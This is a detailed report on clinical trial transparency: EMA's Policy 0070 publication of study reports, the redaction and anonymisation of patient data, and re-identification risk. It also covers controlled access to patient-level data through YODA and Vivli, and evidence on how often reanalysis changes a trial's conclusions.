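The Tamiflu reviewers spent years asking for study reports, and GSK agreed to post its trial results online only after New York's attorney general sued it. Since October 2016, EMA has published the study reports behind new drug applications under Policy 0070, without waiting for a request. Companies redact parts of these reports before publication, so readers can check only what remains in the documents the policy covers.

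### What the policy covers

Policy 0070 covers drugs whose makers apply to EMA for approval across the EU. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency publishes the study reports for each application, together with a clinical overview, in which the company analyses its evidence, and a longer factual summary. Each report comes with its protocol, a blank case report form and documentation of the statistical methods. The policy applies whatever the outcome, so EMA should also publish the reports on drugs it rejected.

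The policy applies from 1 January 2015 to applications to sell a new drug, and from 1 July 2015 to applications to add a new use, strength or form to an existing one. It does not cover earlier applications, drugs that only national agencies have approved, or trials that independent investigators ran and never sent to EMA.

Most patient-by-patient records stay unpublished because the policy excludes the appendices with the patient listings and the completed case report forms. Some individual data remain in the body of the report, mainly in the short narratives of serious adverse events. Companies may remove listings of abnormal laboratory values from the body but must keep and anonymise any other listings there, according to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025).

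Researchers could use these documents to do much of the work of repeating the Tamiflu review on a newer drug. For a reanalysis like that of Study 329, they could compare the reported outcomes with the protocol, but could not recode most of the adverse events from the investigators' original words.

Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen, and users who identify themselves can also download and print them. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants. Researchers outside the EU can use the website, although EMA no longer processes their access requests.

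EMA also watermarks each page with a statement that nobody may use the document to support an application to sell a drug. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* explains that sponsors feared competitors would use copied reports to win approval in other countries. A foreign regulator can see from the watermark where a page came from, but can still accept the page.

### One application, from invitation to publication

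Suppose that a company has applied to sell a new drug. EMA's scientific committee assesses the application and gives an opinion, and the European Commission then makes the formal decision. Quigley (2024), in *Clinical data publication*, sets out how publication fits around the assessment, and EMA's answers to companies fill in the details:

1. On day 121 of the assessment, EMA sends an invitation with a preliminary list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to accept the list or to say, with page numbers, what should come off it. EMA can add documents that the company submits later in answer to the committee's questions.
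2. Between day 181 and 30 days after the committee's opinion, the company submits its redaction proposal. This contains the reports with the proposed redactions, a justification for each commercial redaction, and a report on how the company anonymised the patients.
3. EMA reviews the proposal and sends its conclusions. If documents are missing, the company has seven days to submit the whole package again.
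4. The company submits the final version, with a declaration that these are the same reports it gave EMA for the scientific assessment.
5. EMA publishes the reports within 120 days of the opinion.

The review process can take up to 84 days, so a company that uses its full 30 days leaves only six before the deadline. EMA's general web page still gives an older deadline, 60 days after the Commission's decision. Under either deadline, outsiders can read the reports within months of a drug's approval, whereas the full reports on Tamiflu went online about 15 years after the FDA approved it.

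If a company does not submit a complete package, EMA publishes a notice of non-compliance. A company that disagrees with EMA about a commercial redaction can ask the General Court for an interim order. In the meantime, EMA publishes the reports with the disputed passages blacked out. This is a considerable improvement on the Humira dispute, in which the court's interim order kept the entire reports secret.

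### Five years with little publication

The first year went roughly as planned, and by October 2017 EMA had published reports from 54 applications covering 50 medicines. In December 2018 it suspended publication because Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam. It resumed in 2020, but only for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments.

EMA restarted publication for other drugs in stages. It began with drugs containing new active substances in September 2023, and the first of those reports appeared in January 2024. For committee opinions from May 2025 onwards, the policy again covers all new applications and applications for new uses, strengths and forms. But EMA's management board excluded generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) and hybrids, which rely partly on another drug's data. Excluding biosimilars matters more than excluding simple generics, because biosimilar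 makers often run comparative trials in patients.

The interruption left a backlog of more than 1,800 procedures, EMA's term for individual applications, according to *Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024). EMA considered working through them in date order or from a priority list, but judged that this would take too many staff and might not give people the files they wanted. It proposed instead to publish an old file only when someone requests it. One person's request would then make the file public, but that person would first have to go through the slow system for access requests.

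The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published 5,370 documents with 2,439,274 pages from 92 procedures in 2025, according to the annexes to its annual report. That averages about 26,500 pages per procedure, and the total is almost 12 times the number of pages EMA released on request that year. Forty-nine of the procedures were first applications to sell a drug. At this pace, EMA would need almost 20 years to clear the backlog, even if it published nothing from new procedures.

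EMA could suspend publication for so long because Policy 0070 is the agency's own policy. A separate EU law on clinical trials, which has applied since January 2022, gives publication a firmer basis. It covers trials run in the EU, whether or not the drug reaches the market, and requires a study report when the trial later supports an application to market the drug. For trials covered by both the law and the policy, the version redacted for Policy 0070 satisfies both.

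### Personal data and commercial secrets

In the published reports, light blue boxes marked "PPD" redact protected personal data, and black boxes with "CCI" in red redact commercially confidential information. EMA has much more control over the CCI redactions than over the PPD redactions.

A company has to justify each commercial redaction, and EMA decides whether to accept it. EMA presumes that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. ICON's *Preparing for EMA policy 0070* (2024), a blog post by a contract research company, reports that EMA accepted commercial redactions on 134 of 1.3 million pages in the policy's first year, or about one page in 10,000. The figure does not show how much companies had asked to hide, but it suggests that very little of what EMA publishes is now redacted for commercial confidentiality, the main ground on which AbbVie fought the release of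 its reports. EMA does not publish the companies' justifications or its own assessments of them, so readers cannot judge the reason for a given redaction.

The company chooses how to anonymise personal data. EMA reviews the company's anonymisation report, comments on it and can ask for changes, but does not formally approve it. EMA publishes this report alongside the trial documents. Even so, a company that wanted to hide an awkward passage would probably have a better chance if it called it personal data.

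Several rules limit that risk. EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), written with Health Canada, tells companies to keep adverse event terms in both the tables and the narratives. If a term could identify someone, the company should replace it with a broader one instead of blacking it out. Companies may not routinely black out whole narratives, and they must explain any redaction in a table of group results. Principal investigators' names stay in the published reports.

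A broader term can still hide the specific harm. MedDRA's highest level has categories such as "psychiatric disorders", which would conceal a suicide attempt even more thoroughly than "emotional lability" did in Study 329. The instructions list psychiatric disorders and suicide as examples of sensitive information, so companies have the most reason to be cautious about some of the harms that reanalysts most want to count.

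### How to calculate the risk of identification

Anonymisation means removing or altering personal details so that nobody can reasonably identify a participant. Names, addresses and other direct identifiers are removed first. It is harder to decide how to handle details such as age, sex, country and dates, which identify someone only in combination. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* treats a detail as identifying if it is stable over time, it differs between people, and an outsider could know it. Most laboratory results don't meet the last condition, since even the patients are unlikely to know them.

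If *k* patients share the same visible traits, someone who knows those traits and is looking for one of the patients has to guess among *k* records, so each patient's risk of re-identification is 1/*k*. EMA recommends a threshold of 0.09 for public release, though a company can justify a different one.

One participant in a hypothetical trial is a 56-year-old woman from Portugal. The table shows how her risk of being re-identified falls as the company makes her details less specific.

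| What the report shows | Matching patients (*k*) | Risk (1/*k*) | Within 0.09? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 56, Portugal | 1 | 1.000 | No |
| Woman, 50 to 59, Portugal | 4 | 0.250 | No |
| Woman, 50 to 59, southern Europe | 11 | 0.091 | Only if rounded |
| Woman, 50 to 59, Europe | 30 | 0.033 | Yes |

Strictly, a group of 11 is too small, because its risk is 1/11, or 0.0909, which is above the 0.09 limit. A group of 12 has a risk of 0.083 and passes. But a company that rounds to two decimal places would accept a group of 11, because 0.0909 rounds to 0.09.

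For public release, EMA advises companies to use the maximum risk, which is the re-identification risk for the patient who is easiest to identify. A single 91-year-old man in a trial of 600 people could therefore raise the whole report's risk above the threshold. The company might redact his age or put him in a group of everyone over 75.

The result also depends on whom the company counts. The instructions let it count matching patients in the trial alone, in similar trials, or among all patients in a region. If the Portuguese woman's group has four members in her own trial and 36 more in similar trials, *k* becomes 40 and the risk falls to 0.025 without further blurring. That is reasonable if an intruder does not know which trial she joined, but it gives too little protection against a relative or colleague who does.

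A low value of 1/*k* does not prevent every disclosure. If all 12 women in a group had a history of depression, an intruder who knew that a neighbour was among them would learn of her depression without identifying which record was hers. Stricter methods prevent this by requiring a variety of diagnoses within each group. EMA does not favour them for study reports because they would remove much of what researchers can learn from the data.

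Many companies rate the risk as high, medium or low, based on factors such as the size of the trial and the rarity of the disease, rather than calculating it. By 2018, companies had used this qualitative approach for 61% of published applications and the numerical one for only 10%. The rest needed no anonymisation. EMA now prefers the numerical approach and asks companies to justify any other. Of the 88 procedures that needed anonymisation in 2025, 40 still had only a qualitative assessment, 31 had a numerical one and 17 combined the two.

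### What researchers lose when details are blurred

Age bands can hide differences between patients in the same band. Suppose that 40 people in their sixties took a drug and eight (20%) fainted. Their exact ages might show that one of the 20 patients under 65 fainted (5%), compared with seven of the 20 who were 65 or older (35%). The sponsor's own tables of results by age group stay in the report, so losing the exact ages matters mainly when an outsider wants to group the patients differently.

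How much information is lost when dates are anonymised depends on the method. The method that the EMA guidance describes as most common shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, chosen at random for each patient. If a patient took the first dose on 3 March and fainted on 12 April, a shift of 17 days backwards gives 14 February and 26 March. The interval is still 40 days, so a researcher can still study how long after the first dose the patient fainted. But the researcher no longer has the real dates. In an influenza trial, they could not check whether the virus was circulating when a patient fell ill. They also could not see that several patients had fainted in the same week, which might point to a faulty batch.

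The guidance also mentions moving dates at random by a few days. If a company moved each date separately, the intervals between events would be distorted as well. One patient in Study 329 attempted suicide three days after stopping treatment. If each date could move by up to three days in either direction, the attempt might appear anywhere from three days before the patient stopped to nine days after.

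Removing a patient's identification number breaks the link between parts of the report, so a reader cannot tell whether two adverse events happened to one person or to two. Readers of the orlistat articles had the same problem. Replacing the number with a new code preserves the link within a trial. But a company may give the same patient a different code in the report of a follow-up study, so researchers cannot always trace a patient's longer-term outcomes.

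Differences between companies also make trials harder to combine. If one sponsor gives ages in five-year bands and another in ten-year bands, the researcher has to use the wider bands for both. A company that uses the qualitative approach may have its own rules about what to remove.

Researchers have little direct evidence of how much these losses matter in practice. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, the review of how researchers have used study reports, considered what similar projects could achieve with anonymised versions. It notes that EMA expects companies to preserve the usefulness of the data, or "data utility", but that the guidance does not clearly define this. The May 2025 version of the guidance gives more advice on which details to keep, according to EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025). It also allows companies to hide interim results while a trial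 is still blinded.

### Attempts to identify patients

EMA's guidance describes several parties who might identify a participant. A company might do it for profit, a journalist might be looking for a well-known person, and an academic might want to show that it can be done. An acquaintance might also recognise someone by chance.

Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, carried out the first test on such a report. They chose a trial of nepafenac, an eye drop, in people with diabetes having cataract surgery. A specialist company, Privacy Analytics, anonymised the report to the 0.09 threshold. A separate firm, Good Research, then tried to identify participants, focusing on the 500 Americans because public records are easier to search in the United States than in most countries.

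The searchers tried death records, social media, hospital discharge data, voter rolls and freedom of information requests, among other sources. They found six possible matches, four through death records, one on Facebook and one on Reddit. They had low confidence in all six and could not confirm any. In earlier tests on other kinds of data, about 23% of suspected matches had turned out to be correct. At that rate, one or two of the six would be correct. The work took 145 hours, or about 24 hours for each possible match.

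This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test in favourable conditions. Diabetes and cataract surgery are common, and a trial in a rare disease would be much harder to protect. The anonymisers were experts, and the searchers neither bought commercial data nor broke the law. Staff of the two firms and of Novartis, whose subsidiary had sponsored the trial, wrote the article, so the people who did the anonymising also helped to report how well it worked. They caution that the result does not apply to reports anonymised by the qualitative approach, which was then far more common.

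Other public documents can make it easier to identify trial participants. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications*, a study at a pharmaceutical company, found several cases in which combining a journal manuscript with published regulatory documents increased this risk. A company that calculates the risk from the study report alone could miss the increase.

An attack also probably takes less work now than it did in 2020. The searchers spent most of their time comparing the report with death records and social media posts, which AI agents can now do much more quickly. EMA tells companies to follow such developments and reassess the risk for future reports, but companies can do little about reports that people have already downloaded.

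### Why EMA has not published patient-level data

EMA planned to publish patient-level data in a second phase of Policy 0070. In October 2024, it stated that this phase had not entered into force and that it would consider the phase only "at a later stage" (EMA, 2024). The statement gives no reason, but other EMA documents suggest several obstacles.

The most basic problem is that EMA usually does not have patient-level data in a usable form. *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (Rueckbeil, 2024) explains that the agency does not receive structured datasets by default, although its scientific committee can ask for them. Companies normally send summaries and patient listings as PDFs, which are hard to analyse. FDA, by contrast, has long received datasets routinely.

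Privacy is a greater problem for datasets than for reports. A dataset links many details about each patient, and each detail divides the patients into smaller groups. In a trial of 600 people, two sexes, five age bands and six regions make 60 combinations, with an average of ten patients in each. That is already too few to meet the 0.09 threshold, even before adding medical history. EMA's guidance accepts a higher risk when contracts and security measures control who can use the data, but a public website has no such controls.

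EMA has also been testing whether it could itself make good use of patient-level data. In July 2022 it launched a pilot in which companies can volunteer to submit this data with their applications. EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% of respondents saw a benefit for assessing drugs, and 93% saw one for choosing which trial sites to inspect.

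Participants said that assessors could answer some questions by analysing the data, and so sent companies fewer questions. They found the data most valuable for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and harms were closely balanced. The report found no sign that the extra work had impaired the assessments. But it found that regulators needed more statisticians and programmers, knew too little about the standard formats for trial data, and lacked a suitable system for storing and analysing many datasets.

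These results are weak evidence of the benefits. EMA sent the survey to 60 participants, and a little over 60% replied (EMA, *Clinical study data pilot*, 2024). The respondents were judging a project they had taken part in, and the companies had chosen to submit their data. The interim report does not include how often the analyses changed the committee's opinion of a drug, which would better measure what regulators miss when they rely on the sponsor's summaries.

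By June 2025 the pilot had included ten applications. EMA has since extended it until further notice. The European Commission has proposed that companies submit patient-level data with every first application to sell a drug, but EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) estimated that the new legislation would not take effect before 2028. The proposal would give regulators the data but would not by itself make the data public.

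Outsiders can already obtain anonymised patient listings under the EU's access law, but these are usually PDF files, which researchers have to convert back into a dataset before reanalysis.

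## Controlled access to patient-level data through YODA and Vivli

Because EMA does not publish patient-level data, researchers who want to reanalyse a trial usually have to ask the company that ran it. Many companies handle these requests through a data-sharing platform with controlled access. Researchers must be approved and sign a contract, and they can use the data only for a stated purpose, often inside a secure computer system.

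The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, based at Yale's medical school, mainly handles trials by Johnson & Johnson. Vivli opened in 2018 and lists trials from dozens of contributors. It is the world's largest repository of clinical trials, according to *Health Data Sharing Platforms*. The two differ mainly in how much control the sponsor keeps.

### Medtronic's bone-growth protein

YODA began with a single product, Medtronic's Infuse, which is recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 (rhBMP-2), a manufactured protein that stimulates bone growth. Surgeons fusing two bones of the spine often graft in a piece of the patient's own hip bone, and rhBMP-2 can replace that graft. The FDA approved Infuse in 2002 for degenerative disease of the lower spine.

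*A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 trials* (Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner, 2011) compared 13 company-funded articles on the protein, rhBMP-2, with FDA summaries and later studies. The articles covered 780 patients who received rhBMP-2 and attributed no adverse events to it. Carragee and colleagues estimated the actual rate of adverse events at 10% to 50%, depending on the type of operation.

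The US Senate Finance Committee began an investigation that June. According to its press release, *Baucus-Grassley Investigation Into Medtronic Reveals Manipulated Studies*, Medtronic employees had helped write and edit articles about Infuse without disclosing their role, and the company had paid the physicians who wrote up its studies some $210 million over about 14 years. In one email, an employee advised against publishing a complete list of adverse events in a 2005 article. Medtronic replied that it had long worked to reduce conflicts of interest. It had also given Yale $2.5 million for an independent review of all the Infuse studies, according to ODT's *Senate Report Claims Medtronic Manipulated Studies* (2012).

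Yale invited applications and chose two teams, one at the University of York and one at Oregon Health & Science University. In December 2011 it gave both teams the same patient-level data on 17 trials with 2,091 participants, along with protocols and internal company reports. The teams could not discuss their methods with each other, and they sent any questions for Medtronic through a coordinator at Yale. Medtronic could comment on the draft reports.

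Both teams published in June 2013. Low, Ross and colleagues later set the teams' results side by side in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews* (2017). The table compares rhBMP-2 with the control treatment, usually a bone graft, and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with rhBMP-2.

| Outcome | York, all operations combined | Oregon, by type of operation |
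|---|---|---|
| Physical health score (0 to 100, higher is better) | 1.9 points higher (0.6 to 3.2) | Front of the spine: 3.7 higher (0.9 to 6.5). Back: 1.1 higher (−0.6 to 2.9) |
| Successful fusion, ratio | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | Front: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24). Back: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Cancer within 24 months, ratio | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00), all operations |
| Cancer within 48 months, ratio | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95), all operations |

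York concluded that rhBMP-2 makes fusion more likely but reduces pain by too little to matter to patients. Oregon found no proven advantage over a bone graft. Their estimates differ less than these conclusions suggest. Oregon's estimate for fusion from the back is slightly higher than York's overall estimate, but Oregon analyzed the operations separately, with fewer patients in each analysis, so its intervals are wider and include the possibility of no benefit. The teams' cancer results nearly agree at 48 months. Only Oregon reported the 24-month result, and it advised caution because the cancers were of many kinds.

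The company-funded articles differed most from the patient-level data on harms. The University of York's *Adverse events under-reported* (2013) found that only about 18.5% of the adverse events in the patient-level data from randomised trials had appeared anywhere in the published literature, and 10.5% for the licensed product. York's main article, *Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion* (2013), also found that pain at or shortly after surgery was more common with rhBMP-2. The published results on effectiveness were more reliable, and York's estimates changed little when it used the full data instead. Oregon was more critical of the early articles, concluding that they had misrepresented both benefits and harms.

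Carragee and colleagues had already exposed the problem using public documents. York used the patient-level data to measure how much was missing, and comparing the two teams' results showed which conclusions depended on an analyst's choices.

Yale then offered the data to other researchers. It received only four requests, none after January 2014, and two of them led to publications. Medtronic stopped sharing the data in summer 2015. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) reports this history and is the most detailed account of how YODA works, though its authors include YODA's founders and employees of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic.

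### A request to YODA

Suppose a university researcher wants to re-count the adverse events in Johnson & Johnson's trials of its antipsychotic Risperdal. The researcher submits a proposal that names the trials, the question and the planned analysis. The lead researcher needs an institution that can sign the contract, so a journalist or an unaffiliated analyst could not apply alone. The team must also disclose conflicts of interest and complete training on the contract.

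Reviewers at Yale read the proposal without knowing who sent it or who is funding the work. They check that it has a scientific purpose and that the requested data can answer the question, but they do not examine the statistics in detail. Of the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data, they sent 36 back for revision and rejected none.

Johnson & Johnson also checks the proposal without seeing the researcher's name. It can point out that a variable is missing or that the company is already doing a similar analysis. In one case, it warned that its cancer trials had not always recorded why patients failed screening, and the researcher went ahead anyway.

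Johnson & Johnson cannot withhold data from a trial listed by YODA once Yale approves a request, but the company has considerable power before then. The statement in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023) that the company "can't restrict sharing data with researchers for any reason" is therefore true only of listed trials after approval. The company does not make data available until 18 months after a trial ends, and it assesses whether it can legally and practically share a trial that YODA does not yet list. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 trials and learned that 83 were unavailable. Most of these were too recent, outside the agreed scope or still awaiting a regulator's approval.

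The contract is between Yale and the researcher's institution and lasts a year, with the option to renew. It forbids the researcher to identify patients, share the data, or use it for litigation or commercial purposes. The researcher must also tell Johnson & Johnson about any notable safety finding, because the company is legally required to report such findings to regulators.

The researcher then analyses the data on a secure platform, using programs such as R and Stata, and can export results but not patient records. The exported results also need checking, because a table can reveal a patient's details if one of its cells represents only that person.

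When a researcher submits an article to a journal, YODA gets a copy, but Johnson & Johnson has no say over its content. A researcher who never publishes must still give YODA a summary of the results to post online. Access is free because the companies cover the costs, through payments to YODA that the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022) describes as grants. Yale's independence therefore depends on its agreements with the companies, and any company could stop participating, as Medtronic did.

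### Vivli's contributors set their own terms

The steps on Vivli are similar, but the rules vary because each request is reviewed "according to contributor's requirements", as Vivli's *Data Request Overview* states. Roche leaves the decision to an independent panel that Vivli manages. *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, a 2026 trial report, says in its data statement that the panel considers scientific merit and what the patients consented to, and that approval usually takes two to five months. Other companies decide on requests themselves.

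For *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022), Siebert, Gaba and colleagues used Vivli to request data on six trials from three sponsors. They wanted to see whether an independent analyst would reach the same main results. A journal had already peer-reviewed their protocol and agreed in principle to publish the study whatever it found.

Siebert and colleagues requested six datasets through Vivli and eventually received one. The sponsors raised various questions, and the ownership of one trial was unclear. Pfizer had bought that trial's data, but Vivli told the researchers that Pfizer did not have the data and referred them to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights to it. After Vivli resolved the ownership question, Pfizer refused the request for lack of scientific merit. Other sponsors, including Johnson & Johnson through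 YODA, shared data for the same project.

Vivli's public list of refused requests, *Reasons for Denial* (2026), names the contributor, which makes refusals easier to scrutinise. It shows that Pfizer declined to share three studies for a project on predicting how children and adolescents respond to antidepressants, and that Takeda declined to share two for a Cochrane review of fatigue in inflammatory bowel disease. In both cases, the stated reason was that the request fell outside the company's sharing policy. The company writes that policy, so even an independent panel can rule only on what the policy covers.

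After approval, some contributors let researchers download the data, while others allow access only in Vivli's workspace. A slow project can become expensive in the workspace, because it is free for the first 365 days and Vivli then charges by the day, according to the data statement in *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*.

### Requests, withdrawals and waiting times

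On 1 October 2026, Vivli (2026) listed 8,711 studies with 6.37 million participants. Researchers had submitted 2,233 requests, which had led to 646 publications.

| Status of request | Number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,054 | 47% |
| Withdrawn by the researcher | 865 | 39% |
| Denied | 281 | 13% |
| In progress | 228 | 10% |
| Revisions requested | 104 | 5% |

These categories overlap, because they add up to 2,532, which is 299 more than the number of requests. Some researchers may have withdrawn after approval, and one contributor may approve a request that another denies. Dividing approvals by the sum of approvals and denials gives a success rate of 79%, but that leaves out everyone who gave up before a decision.

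Vivli's totals do not include reasons for the withdrawals, but Ross and colleagues give reasons for the eight YODA requests that had ended without access by August 2018. Three researchers needed to download the data, two found that the data could not answer their question, two stopped responding to queries, and one lacked the resources to continue. Nineteen of the 82 projects that got access also stopped later, because the researchers had no time or lacked the statistical skills to work on the platform.

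The same problems probably affect Vivli, but its share of withdrawals is much higher than YODA's 8%, likely because a request on Vivli can involve several companies, each with its own questions and lawyers. Some researchers may also withdraw when they expect a refusal. If so, the number of denials understates how often contributors turn people away.

Vivli's approval rate appears to have fallen. By November 2022, it had approved 342 of about 621 requests, or 55%, according to Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022). Since then, it has received about 1,600 more requests and recorded 712 more approvals, equal to 44% of the new requests. Requests still in progress account for some of the drop.

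YODA had approved 431 proposals by January 2025, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025). A year later, the Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* page reported 215 published articles from 166 projects. That is fewer than 40% of approved projects, even using the previous year's total. Some of the others were still under way, but Ross told Clinical Leader that many early applicants had treated the data as an "extra" project and often failed to finish. YODA now checks each year whether a team is still working and needs access.

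YODA aims to decide on requests within 30 days and to supply the data within 30 days of receiving the signed contract. Researchers who timed their requests to several companies report longer waits. *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2023) reports a median wait of 123 days for data from cancer trials, and a maximum of 352 days. Siebert and colleagues waited a median of 253 days. They first asked YODA for data from three trials in May 2020, when the data were not yet available, and received them in October 2021. Their own institution's legal review caused part of the overall delay.

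### Why few requests check the original result

YODA accepts requests to check published results, but only 24 of its first 100 requests aimed to validate earlier research on a treatment's effectiveness or safety. Fifty-seven proposed new research on effectiveness or safety, and 45 planned a meta-analysis. Some requests had more than one aim.

Checks are even rarer among published articles. Siebert and colleagues identified 88 publications that resulted from data sharing on YODA, Vivli and a third platform, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, by late 2019. Only three were reanalyses of the original trial, including the reanalysis of Study 329.

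A low rate of checking weakens the platforms as a deterrent, because a sponsor tempted to misreport a trial has to consider the chance of being caught. If outsiders could obtain data from a third of all trials and checked one in 20 of those, a trial picked at random would have a less than 2% chance of being checked. Researchers have little incentive to check more trials, since a confirmed result is harder to turn into a notable article than a new finding.

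The deterrent is stronger than this calculation implies, for two reasons. Researchers are much more likely to reanalyze a trial that already looks suspicious. Projects with other aims can also uncover misreporting. The rhBMP-2 reviews, for example, were meta-analyses, and York found the missing adverse events by comparing the data with the published articles.

Companies may also be more reluctant to share data for a reanalysis than for a meta-analysis. Siebert and colleagues wanted to repeat the main analysis of each of 62 trials behind new European drug approvals, and obtained data for 10 (16%). Hopkins and colleagues proposed a meta-analysis of how cancer drugs affect people of different races and sexes, and obtained data for 70 of the 203 trials they had first identified (34%). The two samples differ in their diseases and dates, so the purpose of the request may not explain the gap. But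 Siebert and colleagues cite a survey in which 97% of trial researchers were willing to share data for a meta-analysis and 73% for a reanalysis.

### Trials and details that remain out of reach

Most of the trials that Hopkins and colleagues could not obtain were never open to requests. Companies confirmed that 91 of the 203 trials were eligible for sharing, so more than half were excluded before the researchers submitted a proposal. The companies then withheld 21 of these. For 11 of the 21, a company decided internally that the work would repeat public information or that the statistical plan was unsatisfactory. Hopkins and colleagues argue that an independent panel should have made those decisions.

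*Data sharing from pharmaceutical industry sponsored clinical studies*, an earlier audit of 61 company-sponsored trials published in leading medical journals, also found that few were eligible for sharing, with only nine eligible at least two years after publication. Once a platform lists a trial, the prospects of access are much better. Siebert and colleagues later selected 62 trials at random from the main platforms, and had already received agreement to share 90% of them when they published their 2022 article.

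Researchers who get access may still lack the details they need. Of the 70 datasets that Hopkins and colleagues received, 12 had partly redacted adverse events. Some companies had removed rare events, and others had removed the standard terms that identify each event. Twenty datasets came without the study report. Siebert and colleagues found that the sponsor of two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide had deleted patients' body weight during anonymisation, although weight loss was a key secondary outcome.

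YODA's early users also reported that the secure workspace was hard to learn and sometimes closed without warning, so they lost work. They had trouble uploading data from other trials, and some had to use group averages instead of patient-level data for part of a meta-analysis. Researchers can now upload other approved datasets to YODA, but a team that needs trials from both YODA and Vivli still needs permission to combine them.

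Controlled access also makes it harder to check a reanalysis. RIAT asks its authors to publish the underlying data, but YODA's contract forbids this. YODA keeps the data available to the reanalysts for five years so they can verify their work and answer questions. A critic who wants to repeat the analysis must submit a separate request and sign a contract.

A few databases avoid these restrictions. FreeBIRD lets anyone download fully anonymised patient-level data, according to *Sharing individual participant data*, a guide for systematic reviewers. Project Data Sphere, a platform for cancer trials, also allows downloads, but Hopkins and colleagues found only two of their 91 trials there, both with data only from the control group, which isn't enough to check whether the drug worked.

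### The European Health Data Space

Companies share data through YODA and Vivli voluntarily. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on access to electronic health records and other health data, will make sharing compulsory for many of them. Most of its rules on research and other secondary uses apply from March 2029, but those on clinical trial data apply from March 2031, according to the law firm Sidley's guide *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025). The European Commission is due to adopt detailed operating rules by March 2027.

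Researchers will apply to a public body in an EU country for a permit. If it grants one, the company that holds the data will have to supply them, and the researchers will analyse them in a secure environment. The company will be able to identify trade secrets in its data, and the public body must refuse access if it cannot protect those secrets adequately. This system takes the decision away from the sponsor, as YODA does, and also removes the sponsor's freedom to leave a trial off the list or withdraw from the scheme.

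The law will not cover every trial. The second part of Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* cites Commission guidance that its obligations do not apply to data holders outside the EU unless they have an established presence there. Large drug companies generally have one, but a small American or Chinese sponsor may not, even if it has run a trial in European hospitals.

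## How often reanalysis changes a trial's conclusions

Outside analysts reexamined the trials of Tamiflu, paroxetine and rhBMP-2 because people already suspected that something was wrong, so these trials are a poor guide to how often reanalysis would change an ordinary trial's conclusions. Researchers have tried to measure that rate in several ways, and their results range from zero to about a third.

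### Published reanalyses

*Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues, 2014) searched the medical database MEDLINE for reanalyses that used a trial's patient-level data to test the same hypothesis. It found only 37 published by March 2014. Thirteen (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original trial's about which patients doctors should treat, or how many. With so few reanalyses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 51%.

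Of the reanalyses that changed a trial's conclusions, nine implied that doctors should treat more patients, one that they should treat fewer, and three that they should treat different patients. Entirely independent authors produced only five of the 37 reanalyses, and most of the others came from the original trial authors, according to Sensible Medicine's *The Value of Reanalysis of a Clinical Trial*. The typical reanalysis in this survey was therefore quite unlike that of Study 329, in which outsiders concluded that a drug did not work.

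The survey's figure of 35% is a share of published reanalyses, not of a sample of published trials. It therefore does not support the statement in Stanford's news release, Conger's *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers* (2014), that as many as one-third of previously published randomised trials could be reanalysed in ways that modify their conclusions.

### Samples of trials

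*Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018) started instead with 37 trials that The BMJ and PLOS Medicine had published after making data sharing a condition of publication. Naudet's team obtained usable data for 17 (46%). Of the other trial teams, seven never answered, six refused, two agreed but then stopped replying, and two asked for £607 to prepare the data. Naudet's team declined to pay because others had shared for free.

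One researcher then repeated each trial's primary analysis exactly as the article described it. The results matched fully for 14 of the 17 trials, and one analysis could not be repeated because the article described its methods too vaguely. The other two trials had discrepancies that did not affect the conclusion. In one of them, a trial of brief therapy after a suicide attempt, the statistical code had treated repeated attempts by one patient as if they came from different people. After the correction, the rate of new attempts was still 17% of the rate under usual care, and the confidence interval widened slightly, from 7–46% to 6–49%.

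Siebert and colleagues ran a harder test on a sample of company trials that supported new European drug approvals. Their reanalyst worked from the protocol and the data, without seeing the study report, the article or the sponsor's code. The conclusions held in all 10 trials for which they had data, across 23 primary outcomes.

One of the articles, on the antidepressant esketamine, still gave too favourable an impression. The higher dose had failed to beat placebo, so the protocol ruled out a formal test of the lower dose. The article presented the lower dose's result anyway and described the trial as supportive evidence for the drug.

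The same research group also drew 62 trials at random from the main data-sharing platforms. Naudet reports in *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research* that the group withdrew its data requests in 2024, after delays in peer review and contract signing. By then it had reanalysed 21 of the trials and reached the same conclusions as the original analyses in 18. A second statistician had yet to check the other three, so they might still match.

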